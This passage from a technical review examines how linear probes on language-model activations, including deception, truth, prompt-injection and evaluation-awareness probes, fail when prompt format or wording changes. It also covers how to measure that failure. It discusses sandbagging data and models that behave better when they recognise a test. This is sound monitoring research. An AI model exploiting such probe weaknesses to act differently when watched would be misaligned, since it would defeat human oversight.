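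| The same prompt without "Answer:" | 0.90 | Aligned with the bare statement |
| Bare statement | 0.70 | Almost at right angles on simple facts |
| ask-t/f | 0.64 | Closely aligned with ask-correct |
| ask-able | 0.47 | Closely aligned with ask-correct |

Word overlap ranks the prompts backwards, since the two that share the most words with ask-correct are the two whose probes differ most from its probe. It also scores "The city of Paris is in France" as much closer to its negation, "The city of Paris is not in France" (0.88), than to its paraphrase, "Paris is a French city" (0.33), although only the paraphrase keeps the label. The measure is still useful for spotting near-duplicates, since two templates that differ by one synonym are probably not independent tests.

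Embedding distance is one minus the cosine between two prompts' vectors, which come from a separate model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. In principle, this catches negation better than counting words does. But paraphrases share a meaning, so a good encoder puts them all close together, including those that might get very different outputs from a probe. Embedding distance is therefore more useful for checking that a paraphrase has kept its meaning than for judging how hard a test it is.

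Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the language model itself. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(token | the tokens before it) )

Haller and colleagues used perplexity to place typos, odd word orders and translations on one scale. Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. They checked the scale on OLMo, a model with public training data, and found that perplexity correlated strongly with how often a statement's word sequences occur in that data. On this scale, the decline in AUROC appeared on every dataset and with every probing method they tried.

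Because the probes were trained on the altered text, perplexity shows how far a wording is from what the model has read, but not how far it is from what a particular probe was trained on. A bare statement and the ask-correct prompt are both ordinary English and could have similar perplexities, yet the probes trained on them differ. Perplexity can also fail for reasons unrelated to probes. *Logical forms complement probability* tested how well models solve logic problems, without using probes.

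*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) replaced content words with nonsense, which raised perplexity from about 10 to about 30. It concluded from the resulting changes in performance that perplexity is not a reliable predictor.

### The angle between two probes

The cosine that Poulis and colleagues used compares templates through the probes themselves. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) works out what a cosine means for performance in an idealised case. Suppose the activations of true and false texts form two round clouds with the same spread. Let d′ be the distance between the two centres along a probe's direction, divided by that spread. The AUROC is then Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Turning the probe away from the best direction by an angle θ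 multiplies d′ by cos θ. For clouds with a best d′ of 4, this gives:

| Cosine with the best direction | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A probe can point 60 degrees away from the best direction and still rank 92% of pairs correctly if the classes are far enough apart.

Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that the effective dimensionality of its data was below 100, although each activation had 8,192 numbers. A probe's weights on directions along which activations hardly vary have almost no effect on its scores, but they count fully in its cosine similarity with another probe. Suppose activations have only two numbers, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Probe A has weights (1, 5) and probe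 B has weights (1, −5). Their cosine similarity is −0.92, so they seem to be near opposites, but they rank texts almost identically because the first number dominates both scores.

The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / ( √(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. For probes A and B it is 0.995.

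Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested both cosines on 24 datasets. They trained a probe on each dataset, applied it to others in the same domain, and used R² to measure how well a straight-line fit on each cosine predicts the AUROC. An R² of 1 means the line accounts for all of the variation in AUROC.

| Model and task | R², ordinary cosine | R², Mahalanobis cosine |
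|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.441 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender classification | 0.723 | 0.976 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general text classification | 0.057 | 0.936 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.530 | 0.935 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.656 | 0.994 |

The near-right angles between bare and instructed prompts were computed from ordinary cosines, so some of that difference may lie in directions that hardly affect the scores. The bare-statement probes' drops in AUROC on the ask-correct prompt are stronger evidence that the formats really differ.

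The Mahalanobis cosine needs a reference probe trained on labelled texts in the new wording, and anyone who has those texts can measure the old probe's AUROC on them directly. The cosine is therefore better for explaining a failure than for predicting one. It also works less well when the reference is a difference-of-means probe, for which Ying and colleagues found an R² of 0.79.

### The cross-template matrix

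The most direct way to measure the distance between templates is to train one probe on each template and test every probe on all the templates, always with new items. The AUROCs form a square matrix, like this invented example for two bare-statement templates and two that ask a question and end in "Answer:".

| Trained on | Bare 1 | Bare 2 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
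| Bare 2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Question 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Question 2 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The diagonal shows how well a probe does on its own template. The best baseline for any other cell is the diagonal value in the same column, because it shows how readable truth is in that test wording. The 0.70 in the top row is therefore a loss of 0.29 from the 0.99 below it. The matrix can be asymmetric. Here, probes trained on questions do better on bare statements than probes trained on bare statements do on questions, a difference that a single ordinary cosine cannot express.

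The high values fall into two blocks. Each block is a template family, a group of templates that resemble one another and may share the same cue. Leave-one-template-out testing would overstate how well the probes generalize, probably scoring about 0.97, because every held-out template has another member of its family in the training set. Leaving out a whole family gives 0.70 to 0.80. Similarly, for the prompts of Poulis and colleagues, holding out ask-t/f while training on ask-correct is an easy test, and holding out the bare statement is a hard one. The evidence that the first test is easy is indirect because it comes from the angles between probes. The evidence that the second is hard also includes a direct test, but only in the opposite direction, with probes trained on the bare statement and tested on ask-correct.

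Other experiments show the same contrast between nearby and distant wordings. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that a probe meant to detect test situations was unaffected by a change to an academic tone but misclassified most ordinary prompts when they were formatted like a benchmark.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) compares near and far tests for probes that detect malicious instructions planted in what a computer-using AI agent reads. The instructions come in five templates at three positions, on three kinds of surface: the visible screen, the structure of a web page, and the output of a tool.

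| Surface | AUROC, one template-position pair held out: mean (range) | AUROC, whole surface held out |
|---|---|---|
| Visible screen | 0.992 (0.879–1.000) | 0.512 |
| Web page structure | 0.768 (0.446–1.000) | 0.592 |
| Tool output | 0.787 (0.233–1.000) | 0.752 |

The test in the middle column is weaker than it looks, because the held-out template still appears in training at its two other positions. For the visible screen, the probe is nearly perfect in one column and near chance in the other. For tool output the two means are almost the same, but the individual results behind the 0.787 average range from 0.233 to 1. The samples are small, and the interval for the 0.752 runs from 0.616 to 0.887.

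Low values off the diagonal do not show that the model represents truth differently in each format. In Ying and colleagues' matrix, probes trained on facts, logic, fiction, definitions or ethics transferred well to one another but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to match the user's stated belief. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so there was a direction that worked for all of them, which the probes trained on one kind at a time had missed.

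Differences in text length between formats can also distort a matrix. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, accounts for this by reporting two AUROCs in each cell of its benchmark matrix, one raw and one controlled for length.

### How much the training prompt matters

Deception probes allow a different kind of measurement because they are often trained on a pair of instructions, such as "You are an honest AI assistant" and "You are a deceptive AI assistant". Researchers present the same factual statement as the model's own response under each instruction, and the probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction was present.

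Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instruction pairs, sets of factual statements, layers and choices of tokens. They then used an analysis of variance to work out how much of the variation in AUROC went with each choice:

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
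| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

On Gemma, the remaining 23.6% did not go with any single choice.

The calculation starts from the total variation, which is the sum of squared differences between each probe's AUROC and the overall mean. To get the share for the instruction pair, replace each AUROC with the average for its pair, compute the same sum again, and divide by the total. Take four invented probes, trained with two pairs at two layers:

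| | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Pair 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The overall mean is 0.74 and the total variation is 0.080. The pair averages are 0.88 and 0.60, and the difference between them accounts for 0.0784, or 98%, of the variation. The layer averages are 0.76 and 0.72, and the difference between them accounts for the other 2%.

These shares depend on which options the researcher includes. Suppose Pair 2 were a light rewording of Pair 1 and scored 0.89 at layer 20 and 0.85 at layer 25. Moving between those layers would still lower the score by 0.04, but layer's share would rise from 2% to 94%, because the pairs would hardly differ. So the 70.6% applies to a particular set of instruction pairs and layers. Natarajan and colleagues tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 on Gemma, so their small share for layer does not conflict with the large differences between early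 and middle layers that Poulis and colleagues found.

The collection of 57 pairs is also very diverse. Sixteen pairs target types of deception, such as white lies, bluffing or forgery. Seven are controls about non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking or protecting privacy. The other 34 express the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, in forms ranging from "Always tell the truth" to long paragraphs. Any controls in the analysis would raise the share for the instruction pair, since a probe trained to detect jokes should detect lies poorly.

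*The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that these probes learn the label "the instruction was deceptive", so changing the pair can change what the probe is trained to detect as well as the wording. The 70.6% combines this effect with the effect of phrasing. Restricting the analysis to the 34 general pairs would come closer to measuring the effect of phrasing alone.

The choice of pair does affect performance, though. Across ten deception datasets, the standard pair gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and a single pair chosen on separate validation data gave 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the choice was based on the test results.

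The same paper shows how to find template families without training on the test data. Natarajan and colleagues computed the correlation between the scores of every two probes and grouped the highly correlated ones. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another, so holding out one of these pairs would be an easy test. The probe for counterfeit evidence formed its own group. For linear probes that read the same activations, this correlation is the Mahalanobis cosine, and computing it requires no labels once the probes are trained.

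### A parallel from steering vectors

A probe may also do badly on a new template because its training template was poor, even if the two templates are similar. The best evidence on this comes from steering, not from probes. A function vector is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without them. Adding it to the model's activations can make the model do the task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without any examples in the prompt.

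Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, extracted function vectors for 12 tasks on six models, using eight templates per task. The paper tested each vector on its own template and on the other seven, which gives 56 ordered pairs of different templates per task in each model and 4,032 in all. Accuracy on the source template correlated with accuracy on the others at between 0.80 and 0.93 in the six models.

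The templates came in four styles, including plain sentences ("The opposite of ___ is") and code-like expressions ("antonym(___) ="). On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, vectors had a mean accuracy of 0.424 on templates of the same style and 0.438 on templates of other styles, a difference well within chance. Adding the ordinary cosine between two vectors to a regression that already included the task explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in transfer.

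This seems to conflict with the large gap between bare and instructed prompts, but all of Nadaf's templates ask for an answer, so the model always has to produce one next. The same is true of the four prompts that end in "Answer:", which also behaved alike. A template that only mentions a word, without a task, might have been the equivalent of the bare statement.

Transfer between steering vectors does not guarantee transfer between probes, because steering changes what the model does, while a probe only reads its activations. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though Nadaf could not read the right answer from any layer's activations using the model's own output layer. The analogous check for probes needs no new data, because it compares each row's diagonal value in the cross-template matrix with the average of the rest of the row. If rows with a low diagonal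 value are low throughout, the problem lies more in the training template than in the distance between templates.

### Response format and token averaging

Many deception probes average activations over a whole response instead of reading one token. Two informal experiments that a researcher published online in 2026 illustrate how the choice of tokens can change the apparent effect of a format. For both, the researcher took responses that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had collected from Llama-3.3-70B, fed them to smaller models and trained probes on the resulting activations. The responses cover role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

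The first experiment produced a three-by-three matrix of AUROCs for each of five models. The diagonal averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 in each model, but the 30 off-diagonal values averaged 0.468. In all five models, probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging responses backwards, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Format was an obvious possible cause, because the role-play responses are free dialogue and the sandbagging ones are structured multiple-choice answers.

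The follow-up experiment replaced each sandbagging response with one fixed sentence that stated the chosen answer. On Llama-3.2-3B, the researcher applied role-play probes to 912 responses in both forms, once averaging over the whole response and once over its last four tokens:

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
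| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same change of format raised the AUROC by about 0.2 under one averaging rule and lowered it by about 0.2 under the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Averaged over both rules, the fixed sentence changed the AUROC by less than 0.01, so format would appear to matter little if we looked only at average effects. Interactions of this kind are possible even though token choice had a small share in the analysis by Natarajan and colleagues.

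This is probably because a linear probe's score for an averaged activation is the average of its scores for the individual tokens. In a long response, most of those tokens come from the reasoning before the answer, which the fixed sentence removes. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because removing the reasoning also removed the text on which the deception labels were based, and each averaging rule had its own probe. The final test used only one model, and three of the four AUROCs were below 0.5, so neither rule made the probe useful.

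Reading a single token doesn't avoid the problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) moved a truth probe from the last token of the statement to the marker that ends the model's turn. The score rose from 0.628 to 0.900 on the model's own responses, but fell from 0.621 to 0.465 on a test of a persona's beliefs. A position such as "the fifth token from the end" can also land on different parts of a message in different chat formats, so *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends defining token positions relative to each template.

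## When the label and the prompt format coincide

A probe that does badly in a new format may have relied on the old one, or the label may be harder to detect in the new format. A format transplant helps distinguish these explanations. It rewrites items of one class in the other class's typical format and keeps their labels. Suppose a probe was trained to distinguish test questions for a language model from ordinary requests, and every test question in its training data was multiple choice while every request was a chat message. A transplant would rewrite the requests as multiple-choice questions, or the test questions as chat messages.

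A held-out template only changes the wording. If the new template for test questions is another multiple-choice layout, the old cue still works. If it has no recognisable layout, a probe that relied on layout loses its cue and its AUROC falls towards 0.5, which might also happen for many other reasons. After a transplant, the cue is still present but points to the wrong class, so a probe that reads the format makes confident mistakes.

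A simple model makes the difference precise. Let y be +1 for a test question and −1 for an ordinary request, let f be +1 for a benchmark layout and −1 for a chat layout, and suppose that

score = a·y + c·f + noise

In the training data f always equals y, so the scores depend only on the sum a + c. Take a = 0.5, c = 1.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The probe then mostly reads the format, and three test sets give very different results:

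| Test set | Gap between the class averages | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| New templates in the usual layouts (f = y) | 2(a + c) = 4 | 0.998 |
| Both classes in the same layout (f constant) | 2a = 1 | 0.76 |
| Layouts swapped (f = −y) | 2(a − c) = −2 | 0.08 |

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the same three conditions for image classifiers: the original test set, a balanced set in which the shortcut is unrelated to the label, and an inverted set in which 95% of the images combine label and shortcut in ways that were rare in training.

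Testing on a new dataset does not guarantee such a reversal. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) trained question-answering models on several datasets that researchers use as unfamiliar test sets. Most of these models relied on the shortcuts found in SQuAD, the usual training set, at least as much as a model trained on SQuAD did.

### Probes that detect tests

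Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, or deployment. It matters for safety because a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test will look safer than it is. It is also hard to probe, because tests are mostly benchmark questions in fixed layouts, while ordinary use is mostly chat.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their preferred probe from 203 entries that ask the model directly whether it is being tested, with "Yes" and "No" as lettered options. They recorded the activations at the answer once for each option and used the difference between the two means as the probe direction. Both versions of an entry contain the same question, so the question's layout cannot separate them. The researchers also balanced the letters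 A and B across the training data.

They tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, some typical of tests and some typical of deployment, and compared it with three baselines:

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe, layer 23 | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random direction | 0.517 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the probe learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and does not simply exploit spurious correlations. Their baselines show only that neither length nor special characters alone can explain the result. A four-option question and a chat request can match on both and still look very different. A classifier trained on many surface features at once, such as lettered options, digits and common words, would be a stronger baseline. The 0.816 is also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose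 the layer by its score on this dataset.

The probe's mistakes suggest that layout affects its classifications. The researchers found that prompts classified as tests often had more structure or formatting. The probe also mistook real requests for tests when they resembled benchmark maths, such as a request to find the three least common values in a list.

The same doubt applies to the paper's main application, in which the probe judged four sets of prompts that safety researchers use to study deception. It classified as test-like 100% of the insider-trading prompts, 94% of the sandbagging prompts, 81% of the role-play prompts and 37% of a set of short scenarios that give the model a reason to lie. The paper interprets the high figures as a sign that models may recognise such tests as artificial. But the sandbagging prompts are multiple-choice questions that require the answer inside tags,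 so a probe that responds to layout would also classify them as test-like.

### Crossing format with purpose

Viliana Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separates the two explanations for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The dataset crosses the purpose of a prompt with its format, which gives four cells:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Bench-Eval: questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Bench-Deploy: ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
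| **Casual format** | Casual-Eval: opening lines from MuTual | Casual-Deploy: first messages from ShareGPT |

ARC contains school science questions and GSM8K school maths problems. ShareGPT is a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and MuTual is a test of reasoning about dialogues. To make Bench-Deploy, the format transplant, Devbunova had another model, DeepSeek-V3, sort the ShareGPT requests by the kind of benchmark they could fit and rewrite the suitable ones in that format. For example, the model gave each knowledge question exactly four answer options. Devbunova told it to keep the user's intent and not to mention a test.

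A probe could have used length to tell the benchmark questions from the ShareGPT messages, because the questions had a median of 248 characters and the messages only 113. Devbunova therefore divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each band, which left 1,076 prompts in each of these two cells. Devbunova did not match the other cells, so the Bench-Deploy prompts are slightly longer and the Casual-Eval lines shorter.

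Some rewrites also contained leaked answers, for instance in a filled-in "Answer:" field. Removing them raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%. The leaks had hidden part of the failure, perhaps because the probe reads the last token, which a leaked answer changes.

Devbunova compared two ways of training a logistic-regression probe. Standard training uses only Bench-Eval and Casual-Deploy, so format and label coincide. Paired training uses all four cells, with both evaluation cells in one class and both deployment cells in the other, so each class contains both formats. At layer 24, the probes classified these shares of prompts as evaluation:

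| | Bench-Eval | Casual-Eval | Casual-Deploy | Bench-Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard training | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired training | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Averaging over the cells separates the effect of format from the effect of purpose. Under standard training, moving from casual to benchmark format raises the share classified as evaluation by about 97 percentage points, while moving from deployment to evaluation raises it by about 2. Under paired training, the effects are about 3 points for format and 96 for purpose. The pattern hardly depends on the layer. At the five layers for which the paper gives full results, the standard probe misclassified between 94.3% and 94.6% of Bench-Deploy.

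The standard probe's failure is especially clear because Bench-Deploy consists of rewritten Casual-Deploy prompts. The probe was trained on those requests in their original form with the label "deployment", but it classified nearly all of them as evaluation once they had a benchmark layout.

Changing the tone had almost no effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the casual requests in formal, impersonal language but kept them as free-form messages, the standard probe classified about 0% of them as evaluation. Formal tone combined with benchmark format gave 88–91%, slightly less than benchmark format alone. So the probe responded much more to the benchmark format than to formality. These percentages depend on a fixed cutoff, though, so they would not show a shift in scores that stayed below it.

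A test that changes every prompt in the same way can miss this kind of failure. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. They then added the same text to every test prompt, such as an instruction to answer in a fixed data format or a preface about the assistant undergoing testing. The AUROC was 0.996 on the original prompts and between 0.983 and 0.991 on the altered ones. They take this as evidence that the model's representation is independent of format. But the additions were identical for both classes, so any link between layout and label in the original prompts remained.

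### When a format error may not be an error

One could reasonably object to counting the 94.5% as mistakes. Few users write their requests as four-option exam questions, so a careful human reader might also mistake a ShareGPT request in that form for a test. The request's label records where its content came from, but the rewriting may have removed most of the evidence of that origin.

The objection is stronger because a probe for evaluation awareness is supposed to measure the model's own impression of a prompt. Nayan and colleagues asked models whether prompts came from an evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on Devbunova's dataset, where it correctly classified over 90% of the benchmark-format evaluation prompts but almost none of the benchmark-format deployment prompts. The model's explicit answers were therefore wrong in the same way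 as the standard probe's predictions, and the probe may have reflected the model's impression quite faithfully.

The transplant still shows that the probe responds to format. Whether this is a problem depends on the probe's purpose. Such a probe may be enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a model takes a prompt to be a test, but it cannot show that the model can detect tests by anything other than their layout.

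### What paired training may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the probe learns the underlying concept once format no longer predicts the label. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the paired probe was trained on a random 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%, so the test set contains new prompts but no new formats or sources.

Every source in the dataset also has a single label. Prompts from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual are always evaluation, and ShareGPT prompts, rewritten or not, are always deployment. A probe could therefore learn to recognise the sources without a concept of evaluation. Fomin's dataset classifier identified the correct source for most malicious and benign prompts, which shows how easily this can happen.

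Nor does a linear probe have to find anything that the two evaluation cells have in common. Picture the average activation of each cell as a point. Four points in a space of 4,096 dimensions almost never lie in one plane, and when they don't, some linear function gives them any four scores we like. There are three ways to divide four cells into two pairs:

| Division | What separates the pairs |
|---|---|
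| Both Eval cells against both Deploy cells | Purpose |
| Both Bench cells against both Casual cells | Format |
| Bench-Eval and Casual-Deploy against Casual-Eval and Bench-Deploy | Nothing meaningful |

If the prompts in each cell lie close enough to their average, a linear probe can learn all three divisions. A simple control is to train a probe on the meaningless division with the same 80/20 split. If it also scores close to 100%, the purpose probe's success is little evidence of a shared representation of evaluation.

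The perfect score on Casual-Eval is a further reason for doubt. These prompts are the opening lines of dialogues, without the question that makes the dialogue a test item, so they seem to contain nothing that would let a model recognize a test. The more likely explanation is that MuTual lines are easy to distinguish from ShareGPT messages, partly because they are shorter. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the Bench-Deploy prompts and none of the Bench-Eval ones, so its writing style could help the probe distinguish those two cells. Since many ShareGPT requests appear both in their original form and as a rewrite, a plain random split can also put one version in the training set and the other in the test set.

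Devbunova applied the paired probe to 920 prompts from two benchmarks of harmful requests it had not seen, AdvBench and HarmBench, and it classified none of them as evaluation. She concludes only that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors. The result also casts doubt on the paired probe's apparent success. If a prompt counts as evaluation because it comes from a benchmark, the rule used to label the MuTual lines, then the probe got all 920 wrong. If a prompt counts as evaluation only when it looks like a test, the 0% may be right, since many of these prompts read like direct user requests, but then the MuTual lines are mislabeled and the 100% does not show that the probe worked.

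### Holding out a format or a source

The existing dataset allows a stricter test. One can train a probe on only the two benchmark cells, where format is constant and cannot predict the label, test it on the two casual cells, and then repeat the test in the other direction. Each ShareGPT request and its rewrite must stay on the same side of the split, as all wordings of an item do in a crossed split. If the probe has learned purpose, it should have a high AUROC in both directions. If it has learned to distinguish MMLU questions from DeepSeek-V3's rewrites, that should help little in distinguishing MuTual from ShareGPT.

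A failure here would be hard to interpret, however, since all the evaluation prompts in the casual row come from MuTual and may have the wrong label. A better dataset would have several sources for each label and put every source into both formats:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Sources** | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | ShareGPT, WildChat |
| **Benchmark format** | Questions reworded by a model | Requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
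| **Casual format** | Questions rewritten as chat messages | Requests reworded by a model |

WildChat is another collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The same model should rewrite all the prompts, including those that keep their format, so that the model's style is not correlated with the label. A researcher would then hold out one evaluation source and one deployment source, in both formats, train on the remaining three, and test on the held-out pair. This would be repeated for all six possible pairs. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test is similar, but holding out two sources at a time puts both labels in every test set, so AUROC can be computed for each round.

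To hold out a format as well, the dataset needs at least three formats, such as multiple-choice questions, word problems and chat messages. A probe could then be trained on examples of both purposes in two formats and tested on the third. If the paired probe kept its 96-point gap between purposes on unseen sources and an unseen format, that would be much stronger evidence that it learned the concept. If the gap vanished when a source was held out of training, source recognition would be the better explanation. With only five sources, intermediate results would remain uncertain.

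### Sixteen matched pairs

Another approach is to keep format out of the training contrast. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts taken from earlier work. The prompts in each pair share a task and match in style, length and topic, but one says something like "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The probe direction is the difference between the mean last-token activations of the deployment and evaluation prompts, which equals the average of the 16 within-pair differences.

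Features shared by the two prompts in a pair contribute equally to both activations and largely cancel out. If both prompts are short chat messages about cooking, neither brevity nor cooking can become part of the direction. This removes the confound that undermined Devbunova's standard probe, without requiring a large dataset in which every format is balanced.

Heidari and colleagues then tested the probe's direction on 100 unseen prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 from WildChat. They used six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and repeated the test ten times with new samples. In every model, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, although the 16 pairs came from neither dataset. Random directions stayed close to 0.5. Their average has to be 0.5, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, so the informative result is that they varied little.

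This is better evidence than a score from a random split, because neither the test sources nor their formats were in the training data. But the training pairs are matched and the test data is not: MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length, as the researchers acknowledge. They argue that these surface features are unlikely to dominate a direction from matched pairs, but the direction could still contain them in two ways.

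The probe could separate MASK from WildChat by chance, because the average of only 16 differences contains some noise, and part of that noise may line up with a difference between the datasets that is unrelated to evaluation. It could also separate them because the words "AI evaluator" may activate whatever the model has learned about evaluations, including what their questions usually look like. Matching cannot remove this second effect, because it comes from the words that are supposed to differ.

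Several results suggest that these concerns are real. In some layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the probe tended to rank honesty-test prompts as more deployment-like than real conversations. For Nemotron-49B, the last-token AUROC was around 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in later ones. Averaging the score over all tokens instead gave an AUROC of about 0.3 from the middle layers onward. A cutoff set on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and WildChat also had its evaluation side reversed on MASK, whereas a direction that represents evaluation should have the same sign for every benchmark. The 0.7 also comes from the best of dozens of layers, chosen on the test data.

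The steering experiments give the direction some independent support. When Heidari and colleagues steered the activations of four of the models towards the direction's evaluation side, three of the models wrote more about being tested. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average rating rose by up to about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. The direction is therefore related to the idea of evaluation. But a vector derived from the words "AI evaluator" might well make a model write about evaluators, whether or not it helps the model recognise a test.

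A convincing test would combine matched training pairs with test data that cross format and purpose. Nayan and colleagues came close to this with ten Gemma models. They trained difference-of-means probes on contrasting prompt pairs, following the method of Nguyen and colleagues, and tested them on Devbunova's held-out dataset. The best-layer AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 across models, with a mean of 0.70. Probes of the same kind had a mean of 0.73 on the Situational Awareness Dataset, so crossing format with purpose seems to lower AUROC only slightly.

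However, the researchers picked the best of 25 to 47 layers on the test data, and the average over all layers was only about 0.51. The best layer was the same on both datasets in only two of the ten models. For the base version of Gemma-3-12B, it was layer 46 on one and layer 2 on the other. A real user of the probe would have to choose the layer on the first dataset, and might then get a much lower score on the second. The published averages are consistent with a real but modest signal that doesn't depend on format, and also with no signal at all. Scoring the crossed dataset at the layers chosen beforehand would need no new probes and would help considerably to decide between these possibilities.

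## Measuring whether a probe scores paraphrases alike

Suppose a probe is 80% accurate under each of two wordings. Its errors could fall on the same items both times, in which case rewording changes none of its classifications, or on entirely different items, in which case rewording changes 40% of them. Accuracy and AUROC can't distinguish these cases because they are computed on one wording at a time. Researchers have to apply one frozen probe to several wordings of the same items and compare the scores item by item to measure consistency.

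### Five measures on four items

In this invented example, a frozen probe with a threshold of 0 scores two true and two false items in three wordings.

| Item | Label | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation ÷ distance from threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| B | True | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 1.45 |
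| C | False | −1.5 | −1.9 | −1.7 | −1.70 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| D | False | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.13 | 0.25 | 1.89 |

Ten of the twelve verdicts are right, so the mean accuracy is 83%. The two errors are B in wording 2 and D in wording 3.

Let x(i, t) be the score of item i in wording t, m(i) the item's mean score, and K the number of wordings. The within-item standard deviation measures how much the score moves when only the wording changes:

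s(i) = √( Σ [x(i, t) − m(i)]² / (K − 1) )

A and D have similar deviations, but only D changes verdict, because its mean is 0.13 from the threshold and A's is 1.8 away. The last column therefore divides the deviation by that distance:

r(i) = s(i) / |m(i) − threshold|

If an item's scores across all its possible wordings follow a normal distribution, a new wording has a Φ(−1/r) chance of falling on the other side of the threshold from the item's mean. That is about 25% for B, 30% for D, and practically zero for A and C. These figures are rough because three scores are very few for estimating a standard deviation. The ratio grows without limit as an item's mean approaches the threshold, so its average over a dataset is not informative. A better summary is the share of items with a ratio above 0.5, where the chance of crossing exceeds about 2%.

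The intraclass correlation (ICC) describes the whole dataset. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items:

ICC = σ²(between) / ( σ²(between) + σ²(within) )

Here σ²(within) is the average of the squared within-item deviations, 0.083. The variance of the four item means is 2.073, which includes some wording noise that averaging did not remove. Subtracting that noise gives σ²(between) = 2.073 − 0.083/3 = 2.046, so the ICC is 2.046 / 2.129 = 0.96.

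The other two measures use only verdicts. The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes between wordings, which is 50% here because B and D change. All-wordings accuracy is the share of items that the probe classifies correctly under every wording, which is also 50%. An ICC of 0.96 is excellent by the usual rules of thumb, yet half the items change verdict.

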